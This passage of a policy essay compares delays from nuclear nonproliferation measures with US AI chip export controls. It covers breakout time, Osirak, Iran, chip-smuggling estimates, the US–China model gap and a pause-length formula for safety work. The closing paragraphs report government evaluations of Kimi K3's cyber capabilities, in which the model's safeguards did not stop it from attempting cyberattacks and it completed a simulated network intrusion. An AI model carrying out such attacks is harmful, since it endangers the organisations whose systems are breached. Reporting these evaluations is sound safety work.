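where W is the enrichment work still to do and C is the work the state's centrifuges can do per month. Suppose a plant would need six months starting from natural uranium, but the state already has a stock of partly enriched uranium that contains two-thirds of the work. Its breakout time is two months. Halving the number of centrifuges raises that to four months, and removing the stock instead raises it to six. Doing both raises it to 12.

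Breakout time does not include turning the material into a working bomb. It is also not a forecast, because the clock starts only when a government decides to go ahead. A longer breakout time may therefore postpone nothing at all. Its main value is the warning it gives other governments, who need

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, has used a standard safeguards agreement since the early 1970s. The agreement aims for "timely detection" of the diversion of nuclear material and does not promise to prevent it. The agency defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Its goal is to detect the diversion of a significant quantity within one month if the material is nearly ready for a weapon, three months if it is still in used reactor fuel,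 and a year if it is natural or low-enriched uranium. These limits roughly match the time a state would need to convert each material into bomb components.

By this standard, a barrier that any determined government could get through in a year is worth having if inspectors would notice the attempt within a month and other governments could do something useful in the remaining eleven months. It is worth much less if those governments would do nothing.

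### Do supply limits still matter?

*The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) argues that the basic centrifuge of the 1960s is now within reach of nearly all states, without foreign help or any goods that exporters could control. Kemp estimates that a plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million (quoted in Milan, 2025, *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*). A plant this small is also very hard to find. Kemp concludes that nonproliferation policy should focus on why states want the bomb.

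His evidence is the history of 21 centrifuge programmes. According to Nextgov's *Expert*, he found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, and that access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. MIT News' *3 Questions* reports the finding that existing policies would not have stopped past centrifuge development.

A list of programmes leaves out the states that never started one. Suppose 100 governments would like a centrifuge plant, export controls discourage 60 of them from trying, and 30 of the other 40 succeed. Someone who studied only the 40 programmes would see a 75% success rate and might conclude that the controls hardly matter, although they had kept most of the 100 out. Nobody knows how many governments the controls have discouraged, and it may be very few, but the number can't be worked out from a history of programmes.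 Some of the countries that developed centrifuges early, such as Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, also had excellent engineers, so a small team's success there may be a poor guide to what a small team could do in Libya.

Kemp also gets some support from Volpe (2015), who notes in *Proliferation Persuasion* that most of the few states able to make fissile material have delayed building weapons or never built them. If states that have the technology usually don't use it to build weapons, something other than a lack of technology is holding them back. Kemp would still keep some controls. They limit the spread of better centrifuges, and in Iraq and Libya they worsened the governments' own difficulties in organising research.

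Slow supply may also have indirect effects, which Lisa Langdon Koch examines in *Frustration and Delay* (2019), a study of how controls affect programmes they fail to stop outright. A state that can't buy a plant has to build one, or buy it in pieces through middlemen. In the meantime, its leaders may lose power or interest, or other governments may find out and offer a deal. The fading-intention model roughly estimates this effect. If 5% of governments a year give up on the bomb, a four-year delay ends 1 − exp(−0.05 × 4), or about 18%, of the programmes that would otherwise have succeeded.

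Argentina and Brazil both ran secret enrichment projects under military rule, and both opened their nuclear sites to inspection in 1991 under elected governments. They did not stop for lack of equipment, since both had already learned to enrich uranium, Argentina by 1983 and Brazil by 1987. Argentina began its secret plant in 1978, when the United States was cutting off nuclear fuel to countries that refused full inspections, so the restriction may even have encouraged the project. At most, export controls delayed enrichment long enough for civilian governments to inherit the decision whether to continue.

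Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, thinks that Argentina and Brazil had no clear reason to go further, and neither did Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany, which stopped at an earlier stage. Governments without a strong motive also tend to run slow programmes. Because weak motives cause both the delay and the eventual abandonment, comparing slow programmes with fast ones makes delay look more effective than it is.

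*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) ties the spread of nuclear weapons to competition among suppliers. When many countries sell nuclear technology, Gheorghe argues, a buyer can play them off against each other and get better equipment on looser terms. The great powers can restrict the market, but only if they are not competing too intensely with one another. Her theory predicts that nuclear weapons spread fastest early in the Cold War.

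| Period | States acquiring the bomb | Rate per decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 1975–1990 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 1991–2014 | 1 | 0.4 |

The pattern fits, but the first row includes the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which had all tested a bomb by 1952. The free market that Gheorghe describes emerged only in the 1950s. Without those three, the rate from 1953 to 1974 is four states in 22 years, or 1.8 per decade, and the drop to 1.3 could easily be chance. The states with the strongest motives and the most money may also have got the bomb first, leaving fewer likely candidates for the later periods.

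Gheorghe also examines India, South Korea and Romania, and chooses to take a government's wish for the bomb as given. South Korea shows why that is difficult. In the mid-1970s the United States pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to South Korea. The United States was also South Korea's military protector and had made clear that the alliance was at risk. When a government depends on an ally for its defence, pressure from that ally can restrict its supply and weaken its wish for the bomb at the same time.

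### Pakistan's procurement

In 1972, after losing a war with India, Pakistan's leaders decided to seek a bomb, and they tried to get both plutonium and enriched uranium. France agreed in 1976 to sell them a reprocessing plant, but withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. Pakistan did not start up a reactor suited to making plutonium for weapons until 1998, so the gross delay to the plutonium route was about twenty years. The net delay to the bomb was much shorter, because Pakistan could use enriched uranium instead.

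A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor of the enrichment company Urenco, returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with stolen centrifuge plans. Montgomery recounts that the plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and that Urenco had already abandoned the design. Pakistan dropped its own simpler centrifuge in favour of Khan's, but couldn't make many of the parts and had to buy them abroad through a network that foreign intelligence agencies could watch. Kemp estimates that the Pakistani design took six years to complete, compared with an average of two years for simpler centrifuges that countries developed themselves.

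The four extra years are another gross delay, and export controls explain only part of it. Much of the delay came from Khan's choice of a complicated machine, and a country with little precision industry might have needed more than two years for any design. The net delay was probably even shorter. Pakistan first tested a bomb design, without its nuclear core, in 1983. If the uranium had been ready several years earlier, Pakistan would still have had to wait for the bomb, unless the designers could also have worked faster.

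Other governments made poor use of the time. The United States cut off aid in April 1979 because of the enrichment plant. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Aid resumed in the early 1980s and continued until 1990, by which time Pakistan could build a weapon. In terms of the detection inequality, the United States detected the programme years in advance but gave priority to opposing the Soviets in Afghanistan.

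Khan went on to sell centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Montgomery argues that these sales slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. The buyers got a difficult machine without the practical knowledge to run it, and because they all used the same parts, an agency that recognised one customer's orders could recognise the others'. By 2000 British and American intelligence knew that Khan was supplying Libya. In 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and intercepted it, and Libya gave up its programme that December. In this case governments did use the delay, since Libya had no weapon to bargain with and possibly had never wanted one very much. North Korea did better with the technology, but its first test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward.

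### Osirak and the programme that followed

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. If the reactor was central to a bomb programme, the strike ended that programme permanently. Many people have cited the strike as proof that preventive attacks work.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources to re-examine the case in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) and found that the attack had mixed effects. It forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, uranium enrichment, but it also set off a secret weapons programme. Until then Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option without a firm commitment. A decade later, despite running the programme badly, Iraq was close to having a bomb. Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the project grew from 400 people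 to 7,000 after the attack, though others have disputed his reliability on many points.

An attack like this destroys work already done and may also change how hard the state works afterwards. Suppose a programme has R years of work left at its present pace, an attack destroys L years of work, and the state then works k times as fast. The net delay is

net delay = (R + L)/k − R

If a state is ten years from a bomb and an attack destroys five years' worth of work, the gross delay is five years. If the state then works 50% faster, the net delay is zero. If it works twice as fast, it gets the bomb in seven and a half years, two and a half years sooner than without the attack. An attack is most likely to backfire in this way early in a programme, when there is little to destroy and R is large, because the state then has years to make up the loss with even a modest increase in effort.

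For Iraq, R, the time it would have taken to build a weapon without the strike, is unknown. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the strike, R may have been very long, and the strike probably shortened the time Iraq needed. Defenders of the strike assume that Iraq would have used the reactor to make plutonium by the middle or late 1980s, which would make the net delay at least several years. Braut-Hegghammer's account is more convincing, because Iraq would have had to evade both French technicians and IAEA inspectors at a reactor not well suited to making plutonium.

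Nobody used the 1980s to prepare for an Iraqi bomb. Inspectors visited Iraq's declared sites and missed the secret ones, while European companies sold Iraq much of what it needed. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein ordered a crash effort to make one bomb from reactor fuel already under inspection, but war began before it succeeded. Inspectors then found the secret programme and dismantled it. If the 1981 strike did delay an Iraqi bomb past 1991, it was extremely valuable, but that was because of a war that nobody could have predicted at the time of the strike.

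### Whether pressure speeds programmes up

One case can't show how often an attack or threat backfires. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, analysed more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year, from 1945 to 2012. Most of the common coercive tactics were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it. The effect on the target's sense of security mattered most, so Petrovics recommends reducing a state's demand for weapons rather than its capability to make them. *The Right Tool* (Petrovics, 2021) adds that studies which classify a policy only as a success or a failure miss cases where it made things worse.

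Selection bias is a serious problem here too, because governments threaten and bomb the states they are most worried about, and those states were already the most likely to build weapons. A comparison with states that nobody threatened would make coercion look harmful even if it had no effect. Successful threats may also leave little trace, because a government that fears an attack may never start a weapons program. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence from inside Iraq is better on this point because it concerns what a government decided before and after the attack, but it covers only one government.

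### Iran from Stuxnet to the 2015 agreement

Stuxnet was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. According to Montgomery, knowledge of Khan's designs helped its makers. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. IAEA reports show that the number of centrifuges enriching uranium fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to 3,800 early the next year, then returned to about 4,800 by November 2010.

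Officials in the Obama administration reportedly estimated that sabotage had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. The centrifuge counts suggest a much shorter delay. A 22% fall lasting about 17 months would reduce production by at most 0.22 × 17, or nearly four months' worth, and by about half that if the recovery was steady. Even this overstates the loss of enriched uranium, because Iran's monthly output of low-enriched uranium rose over the same period as the remaining machines ran better. The official estimate could still be right if Iran would otherwise have expanded quickly. That is possible, since Iran had thousands more centrifuges in place that were not yet enriching, but the estimate would then depend almost entirely on a guess about Iranian plans.

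Governments used these years to tighten sanctions, starting in 2010, and to hold secret talks that led to an interim agreement in 2013 and a full one in July 2015. Iran also used the time, and had installed about 19,000 centrifuges by 2013.

The 2015 agreement changed both terms of the breakout formula. Iran reduced its installed centrifuges to about 6,100, of which 5,060 could enrich uranium, and shipped out or diluted nearly all its low-enriched uranium, keeping no more than 300 kg. The Obama administration estimated that breakout time rose from two or three months to at least a year. Inspectors also got much closer access, which shortened the time needed to detect a breakout. Iran kept its knowledge and put most of its equipment in storage, so the agreement was openly a leaky control. The main centrifuge limits were set to expire after ten years and the stockpile limit after fifteen.

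The limits in the 2015 Iran nuclear deal took effect in January 2016. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits in mid-2019. On paper, the gross delay was ten to fifteen years, but the limits held for only about three and a half. The United States spent the last year of that period trying to force a stricter agreement through sanctions, but did not get one.

Iran then went well past its old position and began enriching to 60% in 2021. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official told Congress that Iran could produce one bomb's worth of material in about 12 days. That is shorter than the IAEA's one-month detection goal. Inspectors were visiting the main sites more often than the goal required, but other governments would have had only days to respond.

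### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in a 12-day war. They attacked again from 28 February 2026, mostly hitting conventional military targets. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear programme vary widely. An early US defence intelligence report estimated that the 2025 strikes set it back by a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025, *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran’s nuclear*). Ben-Yishai (2026), in *What Israel achieved in Iran, and what threats remain*, puts the total delay at three to five years.

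Part of the gap comes from measuring different things. Rebuilding a whole nuclear industry could well take years, but making one bomb from uranium that Iran already has needs only a small part of that industry. In May, Slattery, Landay and Banco's *US Intelligence Indicates Limited New Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program, Sources Say* (2026) reported that the official US estimate of the time to a weapon had not changed since the summer of 2025. JNS's *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon, says report* (2026) and Middle East Eye's *US intel says war Iran has not set back Iran's nuclear programme* (2026) both give that estimate as three to six months before the June 2025 strikes and nine to 12 months after them. Iran Watch, summarising the report by Slattery and colleagues, gives nine months before and a year after, which may be a misreading of the range. The gross delay is therefore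 about six months by the JNS and Middle East Eye figures and three by Iran Watch's.

These times run from a decision to build a bomb to a finished weapon, so they are longer than breakout times. If Iran had been about to start building a bomb in June 2025, it could have had one by the end of that year. In May 2026 it would still have needed nine to 12 months, which moves the earliest date to early 2027, a net delay of more than a year. If Iran was not going to build a bomb, the strikes delayed nothing and may have done harm, because they changed what Iran's leaders want and what inspectors can see.

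A bomb might still take less than a year, mainly because of the uranium. Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, according to Stephen N R's *Has Iran moved closer to a nuclear bomb*. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities. Most of it is probably still in tunnels at Isfahan. It is in cylinders about the size of scuba tanks, which people could move without large vehicles, and US intelligence agencies reportedly believe Iran can still reach it, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

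Inspectors have also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Since the 2025 war, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, according to AP's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026), and Iran refuses to discuss wider access while under threat of attack. By mid-November 2026, the agency had been unable to check the uranium enriched to 60% for 17 months, although it aims to check such material every month.

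The detection inequality allows a rough comparison of warning times before and after the strikes. Before the strikes, Iran needed three to six months to build a weapon, and inspectors would probably have noticed the attempt within one month. If the strikes added six months to the build time, other governments have more warning than before only if their intelligence agencies, without inspectors, would notice an attempt within about seven months. They may well do so, because satellites monitor Isfahan constantly and Israel has repeatedly penetrated the Iranian programme. But if Iran built the weapon at a site unknown to those agencies, the strikes would have reduced the warning time even though the weapon took longer to build.

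The evidence on Iran's motives is thin but not encouraging. US intelligence agencies believe that the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons*. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) describes an assessment that the strikes would not soften Iran's terms. In the net-delay formula, k may be above 1 for Iran, as it apparently was for Iraq. But Iran had far less work left than Iraq did when the attacks came, so working faster can save it less time. There is no verified evidence that Iran has started to build a bomb.

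So far governments have used the time mainly to fight and negotiate, often in the same month. Under a June 2026 memorandum, Iran would have at least diluted its enriched uranium in return for a sanctions waiver, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). Dilution would undo enrichment work and so lengthen breakout time without another strike. But by July US strikes had resumed, and in November the two sides were back in quiet talks (Salem, 2026, *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*). Even if the two sides agree, inspectors will first have to find out what happened to the uranium while they were away. Former officials told Furlong, in *Veterans Of Iran Talks Say Verification Will Be 'Heavy Slog'*, that success will depend on how much access Iran gives the inspectors.

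## Export controls on AI chips

The most that US export controls on AI chips can gain is time, because they try to keep China behind in a technology it already has, whereas nuclear export controls aim to keep a state from getting a weapon in the first place. Training and running advanced AI models takes huge numbers of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

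### The rules since 2022

The current phase began in 2018, when the United States started pressing the Netherlands not to sell China its most advanced chipmaking machines, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). In October 2022 the US government banned exports to China of any chip as capable as Nvidia's A100 and restricted the tools for making them. It tightened the rules in October 2023. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, but from April 2025 the H20 needed a licence too. The US lifted that restriction in July 2025, and China then restricted H20 imports, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

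In December 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would license sales of the H200, which has over six times the processing power of the H20. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026), exports to China may not exceed half the volume sold to American customers, and the US government takes 25% of the price.

Before the latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026, Chinese companies could rent American chips in foreign data centres. Exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might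 pass them on. It formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and its successor never enforced.

### How many chips get through

The research group Epoch AI estimates that chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate is about a third of China's total computing power, and the interval runs from about a fifth to more than half.

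Smuggled chips are diverted from legal supply chains and then used in China, so Epoch AI estimated both the number diverted and the number in use there. The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations, which together cover about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for nine-tenths of that total. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory found the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

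Epoch AI discounts these cases, because few have been through a trial and some of the chips may never have reached China. It then scales the total up for smuggling that nobody detected. A rough version of the calculation counts three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the smaller cases, which gives 191,000. If reports are 80% accurate, that leaves 153,000, and if investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the true total is

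153,000 / 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000. The detection rate affects this estimate far more than any other input. The same cases imply about 190,000 if the rate is 80%, and 1.5 million if it is 10%. Epoch AI chose 25% partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

The other estimate multiplies the number of Chinese vendors selling banned chips by the number of chips each sells in a year. Journalists found perhaps 38 to 150 vendors in 2024, and each could sell between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. This approach gives a median of 700,000. The similarity of the two totals is mildly reassuring, though both depend on some of the same news reports. Two earlier estimates, from the Center for a New American Security and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are also fairly close, but they add little independent evidence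 because ChinaTalk started from the center's figures and Epoch AI borrowed much of the center's method.

None of this includes computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad, which was generally legal until November 2026. It also excludes the nearly three million chip dies that TSMC illicitly made for Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, in 2023 and 2024. McGuire suggests in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that most of Huawei's best chips may contain these dies.

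Smuggled chips can also cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a Chinese company with a fixed budget gets only half to two-thirds as many. An analyst quoted by The Cipher Brief argues that this keeps the controls effective even at the present level of smuggling.

### How much time the controls gain

Computing power can be converted into time, at least roughly. The largest AI training runs have grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, McGuire writes, which means that they double about every six months. A country with half as much computing power should then reach any given size of training run about six months later:

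delay = 6 months × log₂(C₀ / C₁)

Here C₀ is the computing power the country would have without the controls and C₁ is what it has with them.

Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.3 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and domestic production. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises the total by about half, to 2 million. Smuggling therefore shortened the delay by about three and a half months, with a range of two to seven months across Epoch AI's interval. This result does not depend on how many chips China would have bought in a free market.

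The delay that remains depends on what share of the world's AI chips China would have had without the controls. China's 2 million chips are about 9% of the world's AI computing power. Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. If China's share would have been 20%, it now has less than half of what it would have had, and the delay is about seven months. If its share would have been 25%, the delay is nearly nine months. But American companies have since increased their spending enormously, and China's share might have fallen to 12% even without controls. In that case, the controls have gained less than three months.

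These are delays in computing power. The delay in capability could be shorter, because a Chinese lab can put more of its chips into one training run, use better algorithms or rent chips abroad.

### How far Chinese models trail

Epoch AI combines many tests into an index of AI capability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months on this index, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

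The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a similar gap in April 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind. The method comes from the statistics of school exams. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each question j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

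CAISI (2026) estimated these values for 35 models on 16 benchmarks and asked when American models had reached the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models only two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference, as some of CAISI's results show:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
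|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Translating software, unpublished test (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The gap between two models looks small on tests that both have nearly mastered. Headlines that give the gap as a percentage also make it look small. Caixin Global (2026) reports a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3%. If scores on a test rise by a third of a percentage point a month, a gap of 2.7 points is a lag of about eight months.

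In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It beat the best American models in one ranking of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute concluded that China had caught up. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* puts the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

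That was premature, at least for hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests that involved exploiting real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best models did so about 20 times. These preliminary results cover only a few benchmarks and do not rule out near-parity in ordinary coding. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was warning in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months.

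### Why the gap is not the effect of the controls

The average gap of seven months matches one of the delays calculated above but does not confirm it. The gap compares Chinese models with American ones, while the effect of the controls is the difference between today's Chinese models and those China would have without the controls. Nobody can observe the latter, and no country exempt from the controls is similar enough to China to serve as the comparison in a difference-in-differences study.

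China might have trailed the United States in AI even without export controls. Caixin Global reports that American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in one year, nearly half of all AI investment worldwide. France is a rough comparison because its companies can buy any chip Nvidia sells. Mistral Medium 3, released by the leading French developer in May 2025, scored about 135 on Epoch AI's index, while DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, scored 139. One company is weak evidence, but a country can clearly fall behind without chip controls.

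The gap could also understate the effect of the controls. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a homegrown part, which comes from domestic computing power, talent and data, and a part that Chinese labs derive from the United States. The second part includes smuggled chips, espionage and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder reports that a US official has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. If distillation has kept Chinese labs close despite a severe shortage of chips, the controls may have delayed their homegrown progress by more than seven months, with little of that delay visible in the gap.

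Adjusting statistically for investment would not solve the problem. US cloud companies spend about seven times as much on data centres as Chinese cloud companies, and McGuire attributes this mainly to the Chinese companies' shortage of chips. If he is right, low Chinese spending is partly a result of the controls, and adjusting for it would remove some of the effect the study was meant to measure.

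DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was chip bans, not money. DeepSeek had to restrict access to its R1 model after release, presumably because the company had too few chips to serve its users. AI Frontiers concludes that the chip controls had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models by mid-2025 but might be limiting how widely Chinese companies could deploy them. Even the effect on deployment is uncertain, since reports at the time suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle, many of them in badly run data centres.

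### Can China make its own chips?

McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks that the controls work and that Huawei cannot catch up. In late 2025 the best American chips, made by Nvidia, were about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and the two companies' published plans suggest they will be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Huawei intends to compensate by making more chips. But McGuire calculates that even if it made 800,000 in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, its total output of computing power would still fall from 5% of Nvidia's to 2%.

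If Huawei were China's only source of chips, that decline would add about eight months to the delay in two years. Chinese models show little sign of this so far. CAISI's April 2026 estimate of an eight-month delay is close to Epoch AI's average for the previous three years. But chips made in 2026 take time to produce better models, and China has had other sources of chips. McGuire's figures also understate domestic production because Huawei is not the only Chinese chipmaker.

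*China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic products. China had spent heavily on its chip industry since 2014, but Chinese companies preferred foreign products because they were better. According to the paper, domestic firms' share of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment was 10% to 15% before the controls and reached 35% in 2025. Domestic chips may take half of China's AI chip market in 2026.

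China's domestic chip makers can gain market share without producing more chips. Suppose China buys 80 foreign chips and 20 domestic ones, and the controls then cut the foreign chips to 20. The domestic share rises from 20% to 50%, although domestic production has not changed. Production figures are a better guide to the industry's growth, and they show that it is modest. Alibaba has reportedly delivered more than 100,000 of a chip that it compares to the H20. Their combined processing power equals that of about 16,000 H100s, or a fortieth of Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

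The equipment gains are probably mostly in older kinds of chip, as CSIS acknowledges. The controls have kept China from producing much beyond the 7-nanometre generation, which Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. CSIS also reports that China's output of integrated circuits fell by 9.8% in 2022, but this is weak evidence of disruption because the October controls covered less than a quarter of that year. They would have had to cut output in those months by about 40% to cause the whole fall.

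CSIS and CFR's McGuire are partly measuring progress towards different goals. China wants plenty of good chips, and it also wants to make them without foreign equipment. The controls have delayed the first goal. If the Netherlands had not blocked the sale, SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, would have received its first extreme ultraviolet machine in 2019. According to AI Frontiers, it might now be second only to TSMC in advanced chips. The controls have probably brought the second goal closer, much as Israel's attack on Osirak seems to have strengthened Iraq's commitment to a bomb. A laboratory in Shenzhen has reportedly built an extreme ultraviolet machine from old parts. Once China can make such machines in quantity, the United States will no longer be able to impose any delay, so a fair account has to weigh the months gained now against that loss.

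The H200 decision tested both views. McGuire warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or later. By mid-July a US official had told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each by August. Together, these shipments are less than 1% of the three million McGuire warned about.

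By then the main obstacle was Beijing, which was approving imports case by case, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). McGuire had called China's earlier refusal of H20s a negotiating tactic. It may have been, but China still limits imports of the H200, a much better chip, so it seems willing to accept a shortage now to build up its own industry. That supports CSIS's view. It also means American controls on the H200 may have little effect at the moment, because China would not buy many anyway.

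### Do chips still decide who leads?

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British institute Chatham House, argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail, even with better enforcement. DeepSeek made a competitive model cheaply by managing memory better and using synthetic data. The paper also argues that Chinese labs are adapting to the chip shortage, and that spreading AI through the economy matters as well as having the best model.

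Better algorithms weaken the controls, though they don't make chips irrelevant. A method that halves the computing power needed for a task gains a lab six months if the lab keeps it secret. DeepSeek publishes technical papers, so American labs can use its methods on far more chips and keep much of their lead. But Chatham House is right if the aim is to keep China from ever reaching a fixed level of capability, because each improvement lowers the number of chips needed until even a small supply is enough.

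Chatham House would add limits on who can rent computing power and who can query advanced models. It argues that evading several layers at once is much harder than evading one. That is true when a lab must get past every layer, but a lab that can get enough chips by either smuggling or renting does not need to do both. The November 2026 rule on renting therefore closes a gap in the chip controls, though some of the demand it blocks may return to smugglers.

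The Brookings commentary argues that the value of the controls depends on whether superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at all mental tasks, is near. If it is, a few years' delay could give the United States a permanent advantage. If not, the main effect of the controls is to shut American companies out of their largest foreign market. The commentary argues that AI progress has stalled, and so favours looser controls.

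Brookings's conditional argument is sound, but AI progress did not hit a wall. CAISI's scores imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was about as capable as the best American model of eight months earlier. When models improve that quickly, an eight-month lead is worth much more than Brookings assumed, and by its own reasoning the case for strict controls becomes stronger. A lead also has value apart from superintelligence, because a model that can break into company networks is dangerous well before it surpasses people at everything.

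### What a lead is for

A lead over China does not in itself make anyone safer. Chip controls delay Chinese labs in reaching a dangerous capability, but American labs still reach it first and on their usual schedule, so the period of exposure to it begins no later. McGuire describes the goal of the controls as maximising the American advantage. If American labs use the whole lead to build stronger models, the controls may still help the United States in a conflict with China, but they add no time for making AI safer.

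Labs could instead spend the lead by slowing down. tilmanr and Schaeffer therefore ask how large the gap would be if American labs paused for safety work. If the lead is L months and Chinese labs continue at full speed, the labs can pause for L months before China draws level. Chinese labs would probably slow down too, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. If a share u of their progress depends on such models, the longest pause that keeps the lead is

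pause = L / (1 − u)

With a lead of seven months and u = 0.3, the formula gives ten months. Stopping distillation now would also lengthen the lead by slowing Chinese labs, and it may be easier than finding every smuggled chip. The formula treats Chinese progress as steady, but a long pause would give Chinese labs time to replace what they had been copying.

Defenders can also use the time. If Chinese hackers get a model seven months after American companies do, those companies have seven months to find and repair the flaws it can exploit. The benefit depends on how many repairs they finish. A government may see the danger years ahead and still have other priorities, as with Pakistan's centrifuges.

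A small group, such as a criminal gang, does not need 10,000 chips, because it can use a model that someone else has trained. Chip controls affect such a group only by delaying the release of models it can obtain, and Chinese labs release many of their best models as open weights, which anyone can download. In the tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, and it completed the whole attack on the simulated network in one attempt out of ten. Moonshot had said it would publish the model's weights within two weeks of its launch.

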